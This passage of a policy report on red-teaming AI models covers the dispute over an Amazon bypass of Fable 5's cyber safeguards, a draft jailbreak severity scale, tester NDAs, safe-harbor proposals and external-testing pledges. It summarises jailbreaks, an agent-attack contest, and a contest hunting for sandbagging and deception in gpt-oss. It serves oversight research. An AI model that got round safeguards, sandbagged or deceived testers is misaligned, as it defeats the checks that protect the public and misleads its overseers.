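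Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is strong evidence about what the Amazon researchers obtained, but weaker evidence about what their technique could have obtained. According to Moussouris, the code they gave Fable 5 was deliberately insecure. A bypass that works on easy vulnerabilities might also work on ones that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic wrote that the technique had exposed no such ability, which is reassuring, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. A public test by CAISI on harder code would have been more convincing.

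The arguments defending Fable 5 also aren't fully consistent. Moussouris described the result as the model working as intended, while Anthropic later treated it as a borderline case in the classifiers' safety margin. If the classifiers should have blocked the request, letting it through was a mistake, even if a harmless one. The fairest reading of the public evidence is that the safeguards failed in a minor way, and that taking the model away from everyone was out of proportion to the demonstrated harm.

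### Why both claims can be true

Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and Amazon had found a bypass. Both claims can be true, because a bypass may work on only one task. Much of the public confusion arose because they seem to conflict.

Suppose a model is meant to refuse ten questions, and testers get it to answer all of them, using a different jailbreak for each. The developer could still truthfully announce that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, since each jailbreak worked on only one question, but users would be right to feel misled.

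The distinction is still useful because an attacker who needs a separate technique for each task has to do more work and gives the developer more chances to notice. Anthropic had also disclosed narrower failures in the system card, published three days before the suspension. The card described two single-task jailbreaks from the public bounty and the Firefox exploit by Trajectory Labs, so nobody who had read it should have been surprised by another narrow bypass.

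But few people read a system card of more than 300 pages, and "no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours" sounds like a promise that the safeguards work. A better summary would have included the partial successes in the same sentence. It might also have stated Anthropic's actual standard, that the safeguards should withstand "several days of continuous attack" by top experts. That standard is much easier to understand, and it shows that Anthropic expected someone to get through eventually.

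### What changed afterwards

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with its new classifier for the Amazon technique. Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests this classifier blocks. According to Anthropic, CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong".

When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could already find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so if Anthropic's account is right, the classifier does little to stop anyone from getting the information that led to the order. It may still help against attempts to use the same technique on harder targets, which would need Fable 5's greater ability. The classifier also interrupts programmers more often.

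Anthropic also opened a HackerOne program for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and announced a team to watch its main channels for such reports around the clock. These measures should help researchers who don't know whom to contact. They would probably not have prevented the June crisis, because Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass and the disagreement was over how serious it was.

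The promise of early government access addresses that disagreement more directly. Government partners would get the safeguards as well as the models, with Anthropic staff to help test them. Anthropic also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the fixes for independent testing. It promised no new role for bounty participants. Government evaluators had also worked on Fable 5 before its launch, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials hadn't objected to the release date. Earlier access will therefore help only if evaluators have enough time and their results reach the officials who make the decision.

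### Scoring the Amazon finding

Anthropic's other response was its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The sum of the scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability determines a provisional level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. An assessor may raise this level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

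If a jailbreak has no capability gain, meaning it gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer, Anthropic rates it CJS-0 without considering the other three scores.

The Amazon finding shows how much depends on this rule. The scores below are this report's illustration, not Anthropic's. The first set assumes that Anthropic's tests fully describe the bypass, and the second assumes that the technique would also have worked on vulnerabilities that weaker models can't find.

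| Criterion | Accepting Anthropic's tests | Assuming it works on harder targets |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models could do the same | Above zero, and possibly high |
| Breadth | Not needed | Low to medium: several vulnerabilities, but mainly one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Not needed | Medium to high: little skill with language models, but some manual work |
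| Discoverability | Not needed | Full score, since news reports described the technique |
| Provisional level | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0, depending mainly on capability gain |

The first set of scores seems better supported, because the second relies on an ability that nobody has publicly demonstrated with this technique. But the scale alone would not have ended the argument in June, because Anthropic would have scored the capability gain as zero and officials would have scored it higher. The scale would at least have shown them what to test. A neutral body such as CAISI could then have run the bypass on difficult code and compared the results with those of weaker models.

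Measuring a jailbreak's severity against existing tools makes sense, because blocking it in one model does little good if attackers can get the same help from another. But if one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, similar jailbreaks of everyone else's models become less severe on the scale, although the public is no safer. A developer could then use a competitor's weaker safeguards to justify its own poor ones.

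The discoverability criterion also means that publicity can raise a jailbreak's severity score when nothing about the model has changed. A technique scores zero on this criterion if a trusted tester keeps it confidential and gets the maximum score once newspapers have printed it. The criterion is still a fair measure of immediate danger.

Anthropic drafted the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its post still describes the scale as an early draft, so it is better treated as a proposal than an industry standard.

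### How the safeguards have moved since July

Anthropic has loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards since launch, when it blocked almost all biology requests because it couldn't reliably identify the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on August 7 that a revised classifier had cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. People can now ask Fable 5 to explain their lab results, for example. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

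Anthropic consulted internal and external experts on the changes and checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful requests. The announcement doesn't include results from a bounty or an outside attack on the revised version. Such a large change in what the classifier blocks could create new gaps, so earlier red-teaming results may not apply to the new version.

Anthropic also loosened the cyber safeguards with its next model, Fable 5.1, released on September 1. It reported that the new safeguards wrongly block 60 percent fewer harmless cybersecurity requests, partly because users may now ask the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic confirms in the Fable 5.1 system card that it allows this deliberately. Less than three months after the Amazon researchers' bypass in June, Anthropic therefore permitted most of what they had used it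 to obtain.

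## What testers may say in public

The public could follow the dispute over Fable 5 because officials and people close to Amazon and Anthropic talked to reporters. A tester who made a similar finding in a red-teaming network or jailbreak bounty would usually have to keep it secret, even if the developer ignored the warning, because both kinds of program require an NDA.

### The confidentiality terms

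OpenAI warned in its call for network members that red-teaming work is often covered by NDAs or stays confidential "for an indefinite period". Members may still publish their other research and take other jobs, and they can discuss red-teaming practices and findings with each other in general terms. A chemist in the network could therefore publish a study of how well public models answer chemistry questions. But if the chemist has already learned from a red-teaming campaign which questions a model handles badly, it is hard to tell which ideas are confidential, and a cautious chemist might drop the study.

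OpenAI's biology bounties let testers say less. When OpenAI opened the first one in July 2025, it stated that the NDA covers all prompts, completions (the model's answers), findings and communications. For a tester who disagrees with OpenAI, "communications" matters most, because it presumably includes the messages in which OpenAI explains why it rejected a report. OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5 and again for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. When it announced the standing program in July 2026, it still required an NDA but didn't list what the NDA covers.

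Under Anthropic's March 2026 terms, participants may disclose that the bounty exists and that they take part in it. They need Anthropic's express permission to disclose anything else, including the test questions, the classifiers, the models, the names of other participants, and any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". A participant can therefore mention the bounty in a job interview but needs permission to say whether they won. Anthropic didn't give the disclosure rules for its separate program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 when it announced that program, so they may differ.

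Anthropic may use, store, share and publish everything participants submit, including what they type into the model as well as their reports, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them. The clause has a practical reason to be this broad, since a company can't easily remove successful attacks from a classifier after training on them. But Anthropic could publish a participant's jailbreak in a paper while the participant still couldn't mention it in a talk. The terms also don't promise credit, whereas in its bounty for software flaws, Anthropic offers to name the finder in anything it publishes.

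### When the tester and the developer disagree

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak that gets a model to answer four of five forbidden biology questions in detail. The developer calls the problem minor because the technique failed on the fifth question, and releases its next model with the same weakness. The tester thinks this is dangerous and wants to warn somebody. The table shows what the published terms allow.

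| The tester's position | The public | A regulator | Another developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of OpenAI's network | Nothing from the campaign | No stated exception | Nothing from the campaign |
| Participant in an OpenAI biology bounty | Nothing about the jailbreak or OpenAI's response | No stated exception | Nothing about the jailbreak |
| Participant in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | Only that the bounty exists and that the tester takes part | Nothing more without Anthropic's permission | Nothing more without Anthropic's permission |
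| Researcher with no NDA | Anything lawful, at the risk of an account ban | The same | The same |

The NDA that a tester signs may allow more disclosure than the published terms do. NDAs commonly make exceptions for information that was already public or that a court orders someone to reveal, and some also make one for reports to the authorities. But a tester who has read only the published terms would reasonably assume that disclosure is almost never allowed.

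The ban on warning other developers seems the hardest to justify. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's, and the second company can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. For software flaws, Anthropic's security bounty does let researchers report similar vulnerabilities to other organizations, and Anthropic promises never to restrict this. In an earlier disclosure policy, closed in May 2026, Anthropic (2026) even asked researchers who found a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately. It could allow the same for jailbreaks, provided the tester tells only the other company's safety team.

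A researcher who already has a jailbreak and hasn't signed anything can either publish it or submit it to Anthropic for up to $35,000. The prize pays for the researcher's silence as well as the finding, because anyone who submits a jailbreak then needs permission to discuss it.

### Whether whistleblower law helps

Whistleblower law might let the tester go to a regulator, but it fits this case badly. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a suspected violation of the law, and a disagreement over whether a jailbreak is minor usually doesn't involve one. Many also protect only employees. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of frontier AI models, protects employees whose work involves serious safety risks. A bounty participant isn't an employee, and a network member who works a few hours a year probably isn't one either. The European Union's whistleblower directive also covers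 contractors and self-employed people, but it is unclear whether entering a prize contest counts as work.

The tester would be in a stronger position if the developer then announced that nobody had found a serious jailbreak. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the tester could report a possible violation instead of a difference of opinion. US trade secret law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. Courts are also often reluctant to enforce an NDA against such a report.

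None of this gives testers a clear right to talk to a newspaper or warn a rival developer. They would also need to find an official willing to act on their report. Amazon's chief executive could bring up the Fable 5 finding on a call with the White House, but few bounty participants could do that.

### The deadline in software security

After decades of argument about secrecy, many software companies and researchers have settled on *coordinated disclosure*. The researcher reports a flaw privately and may publish it after the company has had some time to fix it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual period as 90 days. A researcher who tells a shop on March 1 that its website leaks customers' invoices could publish on May 30, even if the shop thinks the leak is minor.

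The tester with the biology jailbreak has no such deadline. A deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, and it eventually brings a disagreement about severity to people who can judge it for themselves.

Paid programs for software flaws are often stricter than this. In its security bounty, Anthropic writes that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also tells them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until they have its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for confirming. A researcher who never received confirmation would therefore never be permitted to publish, despite the stated right to do so. Still, Anthropic assumes that software flaws will become public, and it makes no such assumption in its jailbreak bounty.

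A good reason not to copy the 90-day rule exactly is that jailbreaks are harder to fix than leaking web pages. Publishing the prompt on day 91 could help someone find a variation that still works, and the harm could be severe if the jailbreak reveals how to make a biological weapon.

### What a developer could publish safely

Keeping the questions secret is also reasonable, partly because a published set would quickly lose its value as a test. A developer could train its model to refuse exactly those questions, and participants could work out in advance what a passing answer should contain. The developer would then have to write new questions, making it harder to compare rounds.

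But these arguments apply only to the technique and the questions. In the example, the developer could announce that a tester reported a jailbreak on March 1 that got the model to answer four of five questions, and that it rated the problem minor, released the next model on April 10, and fixed the flaw on June 2. The public would learn that the company released a model with a known flaw and took three months to fix it, and the announcement would give attackers almost nothing useful. To avoid advertising a jailbreak that still works, the developer could delay the announcement until it has a fix or until 90 days have passed, whichever comes first.

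Anthropic's draft severity scale could provide the rating for cyber jailbreaks. But it gives confidential techniques a zero for discoverability, so the developer's own NDA would lower the severity rating of what its testers find. Publishing all four scores would show readers whether a total is low because the jailbreak is harmless or because the technique is confidential.

Outside evaluators already publish information of this kind. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested the safety of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. METR's published table of recommendations shows that OpenAI implemented 8 of 17, including 5 of the 6 with high urgency. The table contains no instructions for misusing the models.

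METR wasn't completely free to say what it wanted either. OpenAI reviewed its text before publication and asked METR to remove a comparison between a published paper and a confidential draft. The comparison mattered because it concerned METR's recommendation that OpenAI set clear criteria for its risk thresholds. METR still kept its conclusions and told readers about the edit, neither of which bounty participants can do under the published terms.

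### Researchers outside the programs

A researcher who never signs an NDA can say more but has less protection. Longpre and colleagues examined seven AI companies' policies in March 2024 and found that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most sensitive flaws, including jailbreaks. These terms exist to stop malicious users, but they also let a company close researchers' accounts or sue them.

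An account ban is the more immediate threat, since a developer can impose one without going to court. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generator company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its images copied existing work. It gave no warning, explanation or refund. Lost subscription fees can soon reach hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult when a company also blocks the researcher's credit card and email address.

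The legal risk comes mainly from two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorized access to a computer, and a developer might argue that a jailbreak is unauthorized access. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that applying this law to attacks on AI models is legally complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over breaking technical locks on copyrighted material. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, as saying that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

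Longpre and colleagues report that this uncertainty leads some researchers to study milder problems because they seem safer, or to share serious findings only with close contacts. Others test models with downloadable weights, which they can run at home without an account. This evidence comes from informal discussions within the group and with other colleagues, who wanted companies to change their rules, so it can't show how common these effects are. It may understate the problem, because people who gave up on the research weren't part of the discussions. However, Longpre and colleagues also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

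### The safe-harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer two *safe harbors* to researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules. One is a promise not to sue them, and the other is a promise not to ban their accounts.

To protect researchers legally, a company would treat good-faith research as authorized access, bring no legal claims for bypassing technical protections, and waive any conflicting terms of service. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, protect other people's data, and normally keep the details confidential for an agreed period. Most importantly, the company couldn't be the only judge of good faith, because it could then withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it.

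One objection is that criminals could call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on what people did, which a court could check afterwards. Someone who extracted dangerous instructions and never reported the flaw would not be protected. Checking afterwards works well for lawsuits, which are slow anyway, but less well for account bans, because a developer who sees someone extracting information about pathogens can't wait months to find out whether they will report the flaw.

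The authors therefore suggest that, to protect researchers' accounts, universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse. The University of Michigan played a similar role for researchers who wanted data from Meta's social networks. A company that prefers to control approvals could instead offer an open appeals process and reinstate researchers it wrongly suspended. Advance approval seems better for tests involving biology, though the authors admit that it would achieve little if companies accepted only a few friendly partners.

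Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, three of the co-authors, presented the case to policymakers that June. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) extended the idea, calling for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programs with a broad scope and legal protection, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected. Such a system would let the tester in the example warn other developers without having to decide whom to contact.

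### What companies have adopted

OpenAI responded first, extending its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal. Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat unclear. By July 2024, OpenAI had promised in the rules of its Bugcrowd security bounty to protect research on "model issues" that followed the policy. It didn't pay for reports of such issues but said it might reward academic papers on model safety in a few cases.

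In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies can adopt for their own systems. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to take legal action over it, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. In its guidance, HackerOne cites *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* and the proposal by Klyman and colleagues. It includes their most important condition, that a company shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and adds that a company can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

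However, companies have to opt in to the AI safe harbor, while HackerOne turns on its older one for software research by default in new programs. Adopting the AI version doesn't expand the list of systems that people may test. HackerOne's announcement also doesn't mention account bans, so researchers could be safe from a lawsuit and still lose their access.

There is no clear sign that Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbor. The entry for it was blank in the May 2026 record of Anthropic's security bounty, which could mean that Anthropic declined it or hadn't filled it in. The rules of that bounty exclude jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks people to report by email. They also leave it to Anthropic's "sole determination" whether a tester acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had criticized similar terms two years earlier. CyberScoop reported in January that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally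 controlled outside research more tightly, and neither company responded to its request for comment.

### OpenAI's public contest

In August 2025, OpenAI ran a contest under almost the opposite rules. It invited the public to look for new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open-weight models, and offered $500,000 in ten equal prizes (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025, *Red‑Teaming Challenge*). Entrants could examine the model's internal calculations and use any method that didn't retrain it or alter its weights.

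The organizers wanted evidence of deception, sabotage, hidden aims and *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. Each team could submit up to five flaws, and judges scored each one on severity, breadth of harm, novelty, reproducibility and the quality of the method. Only three of the seven judges worked at OpenAI. The others included researchers from UK AISI, Apollo Research and Anthropic, so OpenAI had much less control over the results than it has in its biology bounties.

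Teams kept their findings private only until the August 26 deadline, which stopped competitors from copying them. Openness could also help a team win, because the contest rewarded participants who shared open-source tools and notebooks (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). The top mark for code went to packages that others had widely adopted during the contest.

According to Durner, one of the participants, the contest attracted more than 600 submissions (*Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*). With ten prizes, an average entry had about a 1 in 60 chance of winning and an expected payment of roughly $830. Winners could also use the results to advertise their skills. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, announced its prize in a press release that linked to its public write-up.

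Fifteen teams presented their work at a workshop in October. Durner discussed ways around the model's safeguards, leaks of information from documents given to the model, and sandbagging. His favorite project by another team came with code and clear instructions, so other researchers could check the result. The weakness it described also affected o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. Publishing the project therefore helped outsiders learn about o4-mini, but it may have helped attackers too.

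OpenAI allowed publication partly because the model's weights were open. Anyone could download gpt-oss-20b and attack it, so an NDA for contestants would not have kept much secret. But open weights also make flaws harder to repair, because OpenAI can't update the copies that people have already downloaded. If that difficulty were enough to justify secrecy, this contest should have had stricter secrecy rules than the biology bounties.

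The danger of the information is a better explanation. OpenAI tested the gpt-oss models before release by training them to be as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the resulting models still performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model below the company's "High" risk threshold. A published flaw in gpt-oss is therefore less worrying than a jailbreak that gets weapons advice from a much more capable model.

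This gives OpenAI a reason to keep biology jailbreaks secret, but not every kind of finding. After a fixed period, it could let testers publish evidence that a closed model lies or sandbags, with any dangerous details removed. Its public Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of agents doing harmful things, would be a natural place to start. When OpenAI announced that program, it explained which problems qualify but not when testers may publish.

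## Whether these programs meet the pledges to test externally

Developers have promised governments that they will have outsiders attack their models and will reward outsiders who report flaws. They can meet the first pledge with a paid red-teaming network and the second with a bounty. Neither program normally provides the independent evaluation described in the European Union's code of practice, the only one of the three main texts that defines "independent".

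### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments, published as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", which would involve "independent domain experts" and cover all major releases within scope. They also promised to pay significant attention to five areas:

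- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of letting a model use tools or control physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias

In a commitment separate from the one on red teaming, the companies promised "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounties. The stated reason is that weaknesses may remain "even after robust red-teaming". Bounties were therefore meant to catch what red teaming had missed, so a company that offers one bounty as proof of both promises has probably kept only the bounty promise.

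OpenAI's network fits the red-teaming promise fairly well. Its members don't work for OpenAI, so they are "external", and a chemist who tests a model for ten hours a year is an independent expert in the everyday sense. The White House didn't specify who should choose the experts or who should judge and publish their findings. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has used the network to keep the promise for each release. For example, OpenAI doesn't say in its GPT-5.5 system card where the "expert red-teamers" came from.

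The White House's introduction to the promise gave it a broader purpose than its wording, describing a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", have them tested externally, and publish the results. A red-teaming network helps with safety, because outsiders can find flaws that OpenAI then fixes before launch. It does less for publication, because OpenAI chooses which findings to publish and the testers can't publish the rest.

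A private biology bounty doesn't fulfill the red-teaming pledge by itself. It covers only one of the five areas, and OpenAI has run its rounds on models that were already public. It does technically meet the bounty pledge, since the White House didn't require companies to open their programs to everyone. But the purpose was to encourage "third-party discovery and reporting", and a researcher who finds a jailbreak and can't get into the program has little reason to report it. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty serves this purpose better, though not for jailbreaks.

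OpenAI has not published the results of its biology bounties, but this may not break a promise. Under another commitment, companies publish the results of adversarial testing "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". OpenAI could say that this doesn't cover a bounty on a model that customers already use, since such a bounty arguably has a different aim. That reading is defensible, but it means that companies have less of a duty to report on a test if they run it after release.

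The commitments also left out many models. The July text applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company had not promised to red-team a model slightly weaker than a rival's best. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model.

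The commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, as the Associated Press pointed out on the day of the announcement in a story carried as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). The companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Wang and colleagues add that the promises outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which the government later rescinded.

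### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 organizations, again including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The quotations here come from an unofficial copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

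The Seoul signatories also agreed to external red teaming "for severe and novel threats" and to "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". OpenAI's network can satisfy the red-teaming promise because its members are external.

A private biology bounty more plausibly meets the Seoul promise than the White House one. Help with a biological weapon is certainly a severe threat, and the Seoul promise doesn't list five areas to cover, as the White House text does. A developer could reasonably count the bounty as external red teaming for that threat, but not for cyberattacks or a model that escapes control.

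The Seoul text also mentions "independent third-party evaluators", but signatories need only consider the results of such evaluations "as appropriate", so a developer can decide that none is appropriate and still keep the pledge. The signatories also agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess the risks of their models. A company could meet this commitment by stating that outsiders have no part in its risk assessments.

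The promise of public transparency is more demanding. The companies agreed to be open about how they carry out their commitments unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. That exception clearly covers a working jailbreak, but it doesn't seem to cover the number of people who entered OpenAI's biology bounties. OpenAI left that number out when it announced the standing program.

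### The European code of practice

The European Commission published its code for general-purpose AI in July 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The relevant part covers models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet those obligations.

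Under the code, developers must evaluate such a model themselves and also have "independent external evaluators" examine it. The glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines these as evaluators with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. They must also be free from its control "in reaching conclusions and/or making recommendations", with suitable contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom.

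This definition allows payment but not dependence. A chemist who earns $100,000 a year, including $2,000 from OpenAI for red teaming, could lose that work without much trouble. A small testing firm that gets 60 percent of its revenue from OpenAI would probably not meet the definition, even if its staff were honest.

The requirement about conclusions is harder for a network to meet. In an ordinary campaign, the chemist submits examples and rates how serious they are, and OpenAI decides what they mean. She draws no conclusion about the whole model for OpenAI to respect or overrule. If OpenAI instead contracted the same chemist to design an evaluation, run it and write her own report, she might qualify, because the definition covers individuals as well as organizations.

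Bounty participants fit the definition less well. An evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk under study, but a talented jailbreaker can win a biology bounty without knowing much biology. The developer must give evaluators adequate access, information and time, which bounties mostly don't. It also must not store or analyze evaluators' prompts or the model's responses without the evaluators' express permission. Anthropic's bounty terms give it the right to keep and use both, and a bounty would be of little use to it otherwise.

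The code lists bounties among the ways to monitor a model after release, along with user feedback and forms for reporting incidents. Developers must also test how well their safeguards withstand jailbreaking, and a good bounty or red-teaming campaign could provide evidence of that as part of the developer's own evaluation.

#### The two exceptions

A developer may skip independent evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process or that predates the code. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of nothing that would materially increase the risk. This exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but it shouldn't apply to a new flagship, which companies release because it can do more.

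The other exception applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A developer could abuse this exception by setting unreasonably high standards for applicants, but it would have to justify itself in a report to the EU's AI Office.

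Both the requirement and this exception were debated. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, called for outside assessment by default, with exemptions only after a failed four-week search. The final text sets the same length, 20 business days. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, reports that dropping the requirement altogether had also been discussed.

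#### Research after release

Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. They must publish suitable criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not sue evaluators or retaliate by technical means, such as banning their accounts, if the evaluators follow rules on matters like user data and public safety.

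Evaluators also have a right to publish that bounty participants lack. The developer can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary". A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would presumably justify a longer delay, but the fact that someone found one probably wouldn't. The bounties' NDAs can stop participants from disclosing even that fact.

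This protection is narrower than a general safe harbor. It seems to apply only to evaluators the developer has accepted, so a student who tests a chatbot at home without applying may not be covered.

#### Nine combinations

The table shows how each text applies to a paid network, a private biology bounty and OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty. Each result depends on the words in quotation marks.

| Text | Paid network | Private biology bounty | Public bounty |
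|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Meets the letter of the red-teaming promise and part of its purpose: "external" | Meets the letter of the bounty promise and part of its purpose: "bounty systems" | Meets the letter of the bounty promise and most of its purpose: "unsafe behaviors" |
| Seoul | Meets the letter of the red-teaming promise and part of its purpose: "external" | Meets the letter of both promises for one threat, but little of the purpose of transparency: "severe" | Meets the letter and most of the purpose of the promise about outside discovery: "incentivize" |
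| EU code | Fails the letter of independent evaluation as normally run, but serves part of its purpose: "control" | Fails both the letter and the purpose of independent evaluation; helps with monitoring: "independent external" | Fails both the letter and the purpose of independent evaluation; helps with monitoring: "independent external" |

None of the three programs supplies the independent evaluations mentioned in the Seoul text. The phrase "as appropriate" keeps this from being a breach.

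### What OpenAI and Anthropic claim

OpenAI opened its network two months after it signed the White House commitments, and its call for members doesn't mention the commitments. OpenAI describes the network as a complement to outside audits, which is a modest claim because it doesn't imply that the network can replace them.

In the company's later paper, Ahmad and colleagues claim more for external red teaming. They list "Independent assessment" among four goals and argue that outside experts make the results more trustworthy by "reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest". In their conclusion, however, they list third-party assessments as a separate tool from external red teaming.

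These statements are easier to reconcile if "independent" describes the experts and not the whole testing process. Suppose the sauce company hires a dozen cooks who run their own restaurants. The cooks are independent, and their opinions of the recipe assistant are useful. But if the company chooses what they test, decides which complaints count and writes the press release, its announcement that the assistant passed isn't an independent assessment.

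Anthropic came closest to citing a program as proof that it had kept a promise when it described its 2024 bounty as in line with the White House commitments. That description is accurate for the promise about bounties, but it would be misleading as a claim about external red teaming in general because the bounty covered only attacks on safeguards in a few high-risk areas.

In its June 2026 post about the return of Fable 5, Anthropic invited researchers to submit jailbreaks "for our review" and promised that government partners could run "independent capability evaluations" before the release of some models. Anthropic was right to describe only the government evaluations as independent, though the distinction may have been accidental.

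### Five tests of independence

Five questions bring out most of the differences between these programs and other kinds of outside testing.

| | Who selects the testers? | Who pays? | Who sets the scope? | Who judges? | Who publishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's network | OpenAI | OpenAI, for time | OpenAI, with suggestions from testers | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Private jailbreak bounty | The developer | The developer, for success | The developer | The developer | The developer, if it chooses to |
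| OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone can report | OpenAI, for accepted reports | OpenAI | OpenAI | No stated rule on when finders may publish |
| Contracted evaluator, such as METR | The developer picks the organization, which picks its staff | The developer, unless the evaluator declines payment | Both, by agreement | The evaluator | The evaluator, often after the developer's review |
| Government institute, such as UK AISI | The institute | The government | The institute, within the access it gets | The institute | Either or both, by agreement |
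| Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest | Open to the public | Sponsors, including UK AISI and several developers | The organizers | Automated systems, with appeals to government experts | The organizers |

A developer that opens a bounty to the public gives up only its control over who can take part. This is an improvement, because the developer can no longer keep critics out, but critics still have to persuade the developer that their findings count.

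A contracted evaluator that isn't financially independent of the developer can still give the public more information than a red-teaming network does. If METR concludes that a developer ignored an urgent recommendation, the developer can dispute that conclusion but can't replace it with its own. The weakness of this arrangement is that a developer that dislikes one evaluator's reports can hire another.

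Government institutes get their funding and reach their judgments independently of the developer, but they depend on it for access to its models. An institute that never gets access to a model can't publish anything useful about it, however independent its staff are.

### A contest run by somebody else

In 2025, Gray Swan and UK AISI showed that someone other than the developer can control a contest to attack its model. Their competition ran from March 8 to April 6 and targeted AI agents, which can use tools for tasks such as sending messages or making purchases. Participants tried to make the agents break their rules, for example by leaking a patient's records. The tools were simulated, so no real data was at risk.

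*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the organizers' account, gives these figures:

| | |
|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 |
| Models | 22, including some that were unreleased at the time |
| Scenarios | 44 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 |
| Prize money | $171,800 |

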